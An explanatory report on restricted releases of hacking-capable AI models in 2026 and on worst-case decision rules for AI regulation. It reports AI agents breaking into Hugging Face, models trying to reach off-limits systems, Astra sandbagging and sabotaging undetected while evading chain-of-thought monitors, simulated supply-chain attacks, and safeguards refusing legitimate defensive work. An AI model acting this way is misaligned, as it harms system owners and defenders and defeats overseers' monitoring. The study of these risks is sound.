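In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was its best yet at programming, but said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of concerns about hacking. A model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it, including zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure.

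If anyone could buy access to such a model, attackers might find and exploit flaws faster than software makers could fix them. Anthropic therefore gave access first to organisations that could fix them. These included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

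In a statement Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company said it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" before it could widen access. It planned to try them on a less capable model. It released a safer version of Mythos in June, about two months after the announcement.

The value of such a head start depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. Suppose it takes three months to repair a flaw and get the update to most users. A six-month head start would then give defenders enough time to do this for every flaw they find in the first three months, but a two-month head start would be too short to do it for any. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It cautioned that the later results might not apply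 to the jump in ability that came with Mythos.

### Altman's bomb shelter

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the restriction in an interview with the journalist Ashlee Vance, published on 21 April as Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). He called it "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to a company announcing that it has built a bomb and was about to drop it on you, then adding that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported these remarks and his suggestion that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands. He said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

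Around the same time, OpenAI was restricting its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests than the ordinary model and could analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI at first limited it to vetted security vendors and researchers, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

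Both companies were warning customers about AI-assisted attacks and selling them AI to defend against those attacks. Altman could reply that the companies did differ in how many people could use the technology, because OpenAI held back only special versions with fewer refusals, whereas Anthropic held back a whole model.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI soon had a more dangerous model of its own. Its Preparedness Framework has a level above High called Critical, which calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. A model is Critical at hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

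- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every level of severity and develop working ways to exploit them, in many hardened critical systems in real use.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A hardened system is one that its owners have made unusually difficult to break into. The framework gives no number for "many", so two careful people could disagree about whether a model that succeeds against five out of twenty hardened systems has succeeded against many.

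### A break-in and a threshold

OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and didn't learn of the attack until a week later. Astra was not involved. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

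OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and added monitoring. The pause is not evidence that a worst-case argument constrained OpenAI, because harm had already happened and even a company with no danger thresholds would have had good reason to repair its test systems.

The later delays are better evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. Uncertainty was enough to trigger precautions, as under Anthropic's 2025 rule. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, but let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company also told the White House it planned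 to delay the release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some advanced training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | It could not rule out Critical ability |
| Until 28 August | Held back a large training run for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements for training |
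| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and announced limits on access | Further tests of its hacking ability |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

An OpenAI spokesperson gave both reasons for the delay, telling Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time over safety. OpenAI did not say how many weeks each had added. Since 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, the threshold can explain at most about four weeks of the delay.

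### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests behind the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that were not part of it. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each, it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

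Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI, got more mixed results. Its main test uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

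Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the experts did not predict well which challenges would be difficult for a model. The template for a hacking safety case depends on such predictions.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both conditions for a Critical rating require success against hardened systems. OpenAI's experts did report such success, and the two groups may have meant different things by "hardened". Still, someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have left Astra at High. OpenAI rated it Critical, which placed more demands on the company.

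### Whether the rating could have stopped the release

OpenAI's policy allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On the day it announced Astra's rating, OpenAI also announced that the model's safeguards met this standard. Two days later, it made most of the model's abilities available to the public. It limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and planned to admit more defenders later.

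The rating for hacking ability therefore changed the terms of the release. If the August tests had placed Astra clearly at High, the policy would not have required the extra controls on its development. Worst-case reasoning constrained OpenAI to that extent.

OpenAI's announcements didn't say how bad Astra's safeguards would have had to be to stop its release. In tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. If an attacker tried 20 different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance that at least one would work is about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past separate classifiers and account checks. Still, the example shows that a much better refusal rate doesn't by itself settle whether a model is safe enough to release.

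OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something on its own initiative. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

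OpenAI released the model anyway, because Astra had done this mainly when instructed to and seemed less likely than its predecessor to break rules. The argument is reasonable, but good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when the model is better at hiding bad behaviour. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

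OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating when it launched the model in November. In practice, the rating has so far meant releasing a model with more protection. A safeguard failure might have kept Astra off the market, but OpenAI has not identified one that would have.

### Work that the safeguards stop by mistake

OpenAI admits that its checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. They can also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. A ChatGPT user may have to review the flagged action before the model continues. If a business is using the model through its own software, the task stops. OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and said that monitoring takes significant computing power.

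It has not said how often the checks are wrong, and even a low error rate could affect many people. Suppose 100 of every 10 million tasks are attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly stops 0.1% of other tasks would stop 90 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate tasks, or roughly 110 legitimate tasks for each attack stopped. That might be worthwhile if each attack could shut down a hospital, but not if most would only deface a website.

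Hugging Face ran into this problem during the July break-in. Its staff tried to use Anthropic's models to defend against the AI-assisted attack, but the models refused because of safeguards meant to prevent such attacks. According to Forlini, the company turned to an open Chinese model instead. Some defenders could have avoided this by having trusted access beforehand, but a company may not know it needs such access until someone attacks it.

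### Tests on simulated company networks

AISI's tests are the best outside evidence on whether the companies exaggerated the danger. In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos on a 32-step cyber range, a simulated network where a model can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. Mythos was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The result showed a real advance, but it didn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network was small and weakly defended.

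AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that follows many recommended practices for defending a network and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models had broken in without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

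| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would rule out a true success rate below about 78% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to this network, and more runs on it would not show how many other hardened networks the model could break into.

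The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their hacking safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The tests support the rating because they reveal a lot about what the Astra models can do. But they didn't measure whether OpenAI's safeguards can stop a customer from doing it, so they can't show that the release was safe.

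### How much of the marketing charge survives

Altman was right that a frightening warning can help sell a product. Anthropic said publicly that it had a model too dangerous to sell freely, and offered it to some of the largest technology companies. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't releasing commercially.

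But a warning that works as marketing can also be true. AISI independently measured a clear improvement over earlier models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI later found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos. This supports Anthropic's claim that the ability was real, but weakens the case that one company could keep it scarce for long. Willison, a software developer without access to Mythos, also found the danger credible and thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

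There is less evidence about how much good the restricted access did. Mythos reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, but Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that nobody disclosed how serious they were. An earlier test with Claude Opus had found 22 flaws, 14 of them highly severe. If only 14 of the 271 were equally severe, Mythos would have found no more highly severe flaws than Opus did.

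The companies' sacrifices also count against the idea that the warnings were only marketing. Altman's imaginary shelter costs the customer $100 million, but Anthropic was offering up to that amount in free use, or roughly $2 million for each of about 50 organisations. The credits would have cost Anthropic less than their list price, and some recipients may have become paying customers. Anthropic also gave up about two months of general sales, although it would have lost little if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. OpenAI accepted a delay of some weeks and a product that sometimes stops its customers' work. Neither company has published an estimate of the lost revenue.

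OpenAI's own conduct is the strongest argument against Altman's suggestion that the danger was a sales pitch. Less than four months after the interview, his company slowed the release of a model because of the same kind of danger. He could still defend his preference for broad access, since most people could use Astra within weeks, while almost nobody could use Mythos in April.

None of this shows that the restrictions prevented any attacks. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The restrictions on Mythos and Astra were mainly meant to stop attackers from finding new weaknesses. The restrictions may have worked, or attackers may not have needed new weaknesses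 while so many old ones remained open. The attackers were using cheap open models and access bought from illegal resellers. A company's checks on its customers do little to stop someone who buys access from one of those customers.

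## Maximin as a rule for regulating AI

OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves how much uncertainty justified holding back a model, but a legislature that wants to limit every developer has to justify the limits to people who think the danger is imaginary. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. Part of the debate was about whether a government should act against a catastrophe when nobody knows how likely it is.

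In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids with physics and the record of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with a record of accurate forecasting was 0.38%.

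A forecaster's track record doesn't help much in judging their forecasts of events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

They concluded that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They added that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied, fairly, that someone who finds these risks so hard to estimate can't be confident of that either. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because they let people check who has been right about AI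 progress.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) pointed out that governments already regulate dangers they can't quantify precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson argued that if a new technology carries a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, policymakers can use maximin, "choosing the policy approach with the best worst-case outcome", without waiting for a reliable estimate of the probability. Tokson called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

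### Three rules and three answers

Defences of maximin usually assume Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. In 1921 he distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it.

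*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) defines maximin and its two main alternatives. Let w(c, s) be the payoff from choosing option c when the true state of the world is s.

- **Expected value:** choose the c with the highest sum, over all states, of π(s) × w(c, s), where π(s) is the probability of state s.
- **Maximin:** choose the c with the highest value of [ min over s of w(c, s) ].
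- **Minimax regret:** choose the c with the lowest value of [ max over s of (best payoff available in s − w(c, s)) ].

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a book published in 1950. Leonard Savage, reviewing the book a year later, thought the rule too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret.

Suppose a regulator can allow a new technology, license it subject to safety requirements, or ban it. The technology is either harmless or harmful. The payoffs in the table are invented.

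| Policy | Harmless | Harmful | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −200 | −200 | 200 |
| License | 80 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A regulator who follows maximin chooses Ban, because its worst payoff is 0. One who follows minimax regret chooses License. If the technology is harmless, licensing it gives up 20 of the available 100, and if it is harmful, licensing leads to a loss of 40 that a ban would have avoided. The largest regret from licensing is therefore 40, compared with 100 from banning a technology that turns out to be harmless.

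If the probability of harm is p, the expected value is 100 − 300p for Allow, 80 − 120p for License, and 0 for Ban. Allow has the highest expected value when p is below about 11%, License when p is between about 11% and 67%, and Ban when p is higher.

Because maximin ignores likelihood, the regulator would ban the technology even if the chance of harm were one in a million. Tokson's argument therefore seems to prove too much. Maximin favours a ban on this table, but SB 1047 was closer to License than to Ban, so a supporter of the bill who relies on maximin also has to show that a ban could turn out badly.

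A regulator with no probabilities could instead treat every state as equally likely. With two states, the chance of harm is 50%, and License is best. Sunstein calls this principle arbitrary, and the choice does depend on how the states are divided. Splitting "harmful" into three kinds of harm with the same payoffs gives four states, which raises the chance of harm to 75% and makes Ban the best choice. The split doesn't change the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

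### How the list of outcomes changes the choice

A ban might itself lead to disaster, for instance if the technology would have helped to stop a pandemic. Suppose the payoffs in that state are 100 for Allow, 80 for License and −300 for Ban. The worst payoffs are now −200, −40 and −300, so maximin selects License.

Another scenario could be a war that has nothing to do with the technology and is terrible under every policy, with payoffs of −999 for Allow and −1,000 for the other two. Maximin then selects Allow because its worst payoff is 1 higher than the others', even though that difference comes from an unrelated war.

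| States the regulator considers | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, harmful | Ban | License |
| The same, plus a disaster caused by a ban | License | License |
| The same, plus an unrelated war | Allow | License |

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up choosing scenarios arbitrarily instead. Minimax regret handles the unrelated war better than maximin because it compares policies within each state. In Anderson and Zachary's simple simulation with three options, random costs and two equally likely scenarios, the average cost was about 4% lower under minimax regret than under the equivalent of maximin.

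But regret has a weakness that maximin lacks, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose a company proposes that the government subsidise the technology and drop all safety rules, with a payoff of 300 if the technology is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful. In the original two-state table, the largest regrets become 200 for Allow, 220 for License, 300 for Ban and 1,000 for the subsidy. Under the regret rule, the regulator should now choose Allow, although the payoffs for Allow and License have not changed. Anderson and Zachary worry that firms could exploit this.

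Maximin can also count against taking a precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate to the water might save the lake, but it might be unnecessary or fail, and it would harm animals that drink there. The worst outcome is that the lake is treated and dies anyway, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret, with the values Hansson assigned, favours treating the lake. An opponent of AI regulation can likewise use maximin by describing a bad enough outcome of regulating.

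### Rawls's conditions and credible threats

Maximin's best-known defender did not think it was a good rule in general. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He said the rule made sense only in special circumstances, and most clearly when three conditions held together:

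1. People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
2. The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines choosing between an option where you either get $100 or get shot, and one where you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, and the extra $50 matters little to you, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that no single principle captures what people mean by precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigation fits our intuitions better.

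Narayanan and Kapoor's essay helps the case for maximin in one respect. The stronger its argument that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, the more clearly AI meets the condition about probabilities. Extinction is also an outcome that most people could hardly accept.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet, since advanced AI might bring large improvements in health and wealth. The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a way around this by treating some outcomes as so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction is a good candidate. But maximin also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a ban in one country can't do that if developers elsewhere carry on.

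Gardiner requires threats to be credible, which makes their likelihood matter again. As Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability. Tokson's word "nontrivial" raises the same difficulty, and in the 1980s US environmental regulators also had to decide which threats were credible. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, so a supporter of maximin has to explain why AI is different.

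Tokson answers by breaking the danger into parts that have precedents. AI already outperforms people at some tasks, AI systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have driven less capable species to extinction. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each part and multiplying them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that precedents such as animal extinctions are no evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The precedents give some reason to take the threat seriously, which is all Gardiner's condition requires, but they are a poor basis for estimating its probability.

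Regulators may be able to grade threats instead of sorting them into credible and incredible ones. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) let a regulator give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list of possible states. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. The regulator multiplies the regret in each state by that state's weight, then applies minimax regret as before.

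Suppose the harmless state in the original table has a weight of 1 and the harmful state has a weight of 0.05. The largest weighted regrets are then 10 for Allow, 20 for License and 100 for Ban, so the regulator should choose Allow. If the harmful state's weight is above 0.1, the regulator should choose License. Weighting payoffs in the same way doesn't work well for maximin. If every payoff is positive, a state with zero weight gives every option a worst weighted payoff of zero, so an impossible state makes all the options tie.

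Dominitz and Manski also allow for outcomes that nobody has thought of, by adding a catch-all state and a limit on how bad it could be. Suppose that in this state, allowing or licensing the technology could turn out up to 1,000 worse than banning it. If the state has a weight of 0.05, the largest regret from License rises only to 50, and License is still best. With a weight of 0.2, the regret rises to 200, and the regulator should choose Ban. This makes precise the common argument that new technology deserves caution because most surprises are unpleasant. The result depends on a weight that somebody has to make up, and in this example a ban has no unpleasant surprises of its own.

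### Sunstein's objections and two questions

One objection to maximin is that Rawls's conditions make it trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein thinks real disputes are rarely like this. Eliminating the worst case would mean giving up what he calls "extraordinary gains" for AI, and might mean keeping everyone at home indefinitely for pandemics.

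Economists have often objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein rejects the objection because the example supplies probabilities, while the case for maximin assumes they are unknown. He accepts that the objection has some force when people know the probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

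Some economists go further and deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, since people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that someone could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about traffic and strange noises, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

The objection he takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often give at least a range for the chance of a catastrophe, such as between 1% and 5%. He still thinks cases of pure uncertainty arise. He doubts that anybody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

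Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a technology would bring a benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million a year at worst. A regulator following maximin would choose the ban, but most governments could easily bear that loss for the chance of such a gain.

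The questions work well on the original table. Moving from Allow to License improves the worst payoff by 160 and lowers the best by 20, so licensing looks worthwhile. Moving from License to Ban improves the worst payoff by only another 40 and lowers the best by 80, so a regulator could reasonably stop at License. If the harmful payoff under License were −4,000, the case for a ban would be much stronger. The method requires people to compare outcomes by size as well as rank, which may be impossible when one of them is extinction.

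Sunstein also points out that a society may face many possible catastrophes at once. If it spends heavily to eliminate each one, it may have nothing left for dangers that are less severe but have a 90% chance of happening. He still concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

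### The worst expected value over a range

Regulators who can give a range of probabilities can use that range without claiming false precision or ignoring likelihood. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler analysed a rule that lies between expected value and maximin. The decision-maker starts with a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. The rule is the same as ordinary expected value when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution.

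The rule can explain a common preference between bets. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because red and black would both need a chance below 50%. But someone who follows the rule and thinks the chance of red could be anywhere between 40% and 60% will value either bet on the second urn at $40 and either bet on the first at $50.

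Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions must act as if following this rule. One condition is that a person who is indifferent between two uncertain options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, since mixing can hedge the uncertainty. Another is that mixing both options with the same certain payoff doesn't change which one the person prefers.

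In the original table, the lowest expected value always comes from the highest probability of harm in the range.

| Range for the chance of harm | Allow | License | Ban | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 85 | 74 | 0 | Allow |
| 1% to 30% | 10 | 44 | 0 | License |
| 1% to 80% | −140 | −16 | 0 | Ban |

Unlike maximin, this rule allows evidence about likelihood to change the decision. If new tests justified lowering the top of the range from 30% to 5%, the regulator would switch from License to Allow. The worst case would be constraining, in this report's terms, even though nobody had settled on a single probability.

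Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the ends of the range are no better founded than a single estimate, and the result depends heavily on the top end. With the AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12% from the tournament, License beats Allow by 65.6 to 64. Three-quarters of the expert forecasters estimated 1% or less, and with 1% at the top of the range, Allow wins by 97 to 78.8. These numbers show only how much the result depends on whose estimates the regulator uses, since extinction would be far worse than a payoff of −200.

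Anyone who can get an alarming estimate into the range can therefore change the policy. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a regulator prohibits or delays AI after dramatically overestimating how likely or severe a catastrophe would be. Of these two errors, only overestimating severity can change the policy under plain maximin.

### One release or the whole series

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a difficulty about which decision the regulator is supposed to judge. She is responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who proposed estimating the danger from AI by asking how humanity might survive it. They describe four survival stories. AI might hit technical limits, people might ban its dangerous forms, powerful AI might have goals compatible with ours, or people might be able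 to keep it safe even if its goals are incompatible with ours.

Vredenburgh describes the precautionary principle roughly as a rule against choosing policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. The principle may not lead governments to a ban, because each new AI system may add too little risk to reach that level. Suppose a regulator refuses any decision with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each release adds 0.1%. The regulator will approve every release, though 20 of them together carry a risk of about 2%. A regulator who considered all 20 as one decision would refuse. Developers face a similar problem when they judge each open-weight model only by the risk it adds.

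Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their cash reserves for years without obvious harm, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Eventually reserves are so low everywhere that one shock brings down the banking system. AI might make economies and armies fragile in the same gradual way, so a regulator would need to test the whole system as well as each new model.

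Plain maximin avoids this problem because it would forbid any single release that could possibly cause a catastrophe. The problem comes from requiring a minimum likelihood of catastrophe, but without that requirement maximin would forbid almost everything. A legislature can partly solve the problem by writing one law for all releases. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take such a broad view, given how they have handled climate change.

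Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would use the victims as a means to an end.

### Whether any AI law rests on maximin

No AI law seems to tell regulators to choose the policy with the best worst case. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity.

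The precautionary principle in European law is also weaker than maximin. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), it bars governments from postponing action solely because the science is uncertain, and applies when inaction is riskier than proportionate preventive measures. A regulator therefore has to compare the danger with the response. The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement of the principle, refers to "cost-effective measures". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle could in theory require governments to regulate the existential threat from AI. Even if it does, governments could meet that duty by requiring a licence or setting a safety standard, and would not have to choose the policy with the least bad worst case.

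Opponents of SB 1047 also warned of a bad outcome, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes warnings that the bill would "inevitably" discourage innovation and make AI business "too risky in California". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 13 days after Tokson's article appeared. SB 53, which California passed a year later, applies to catastrophic risks that are "foreseeable and material", so likelihood is again part of the test.

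## The US rule that required worst-case analysis, 1978 to 1986

US environmental law once required something milder than maximin. Federal agencies sometimes had to describe the worst outcome a project could cause, but they could still approve the project.

The duty arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. NEPA requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as permitting a company to build a port. In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality, a body within the President's office, to write binding rules for these statements. The Council issued the rules in November 1978, and they took effect for most agencies the following July.

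Under one of the rules, an agency always had to disclose when information was missing. If the information was essential to choosing between alternatives and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it decided to go ahead, it had to analyse the worst case in its statement and say how likely that was. The Council added the words about probability because some readers of the draft feared that agencies would dwell on remote disasters.

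In a notice in the Federal Register (1985), the Council admitted that its official records did not explain why it had chosen a worst-case analysis. The apparent purpose was to stop agencies from treating an uncertain harm as zero. Suppose a project has benefits of 50, known harms of 30 and an unknown harm of between 0 and 100. An agency that leaves out the unknown harm will report a net gain of 20, while one that includes the worst case must also report a possible net loss of 80.

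### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

In 1978, a city utility and a private company asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permits to build an oil port inside Galveston Bay in Texas. About 98% of the state's commercial fishing industry depended on fish that spent part of their lives in the bay. Oil tankers already crossed the bay, but they averaged 50,000 deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry). The new port would take ships of up to 320,000 tons.

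Larger ships make fewer trips. If we count all the deadweight as oil, delivering 3.2 million tons takes 64 trips by ships of the existing size or 10 by the largest new ones. If every trip had the same small chance of losing the whole cargo, the average total loss would be the same either way. But the most a single ship could spill would be more than six times as much.

The Corps published a final impact statement in September 1979. It estimated the likelihood of spills, where the oil would go and what damage it would do, but it modelled the movement of an average spill for only 24 hours. From this the Corps concluded that "any substantial spill" might do severe damage locally but would have only a minor impact within the bay. It did not analyse what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo. The Corps issued the permits in July 1980, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation,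 sued with four other plaintiffs.

The trial judge sided with the Corps, regarding a worst-case analysis as guesswork because nobody had a scientific method for predicting such a large spill beyond the first day. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, disagreed in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), holding that the Council had written its rule for exactly this situation. The Corps could project further than its model by using existing knowledge of the bay's tides and currents. The projection needed a base of information and could not be unreasonably speculative, but it could be less rigorous than the rest of the statement.

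The Corps also argued that a total loss was too remote to analyse. The Fifth Circuit replied that the likelihood of a disaster did not determine whether an agency had to analyse it. The agency had to state the likelihood in its analysis so that the official deciding on the permits could take it into account. The court relied on guidance from the Council, which gave the example of a cooling-water system that would draw in an unknown number of young fish. In that case, the agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery and also describe likelier, less drastic outcomes.

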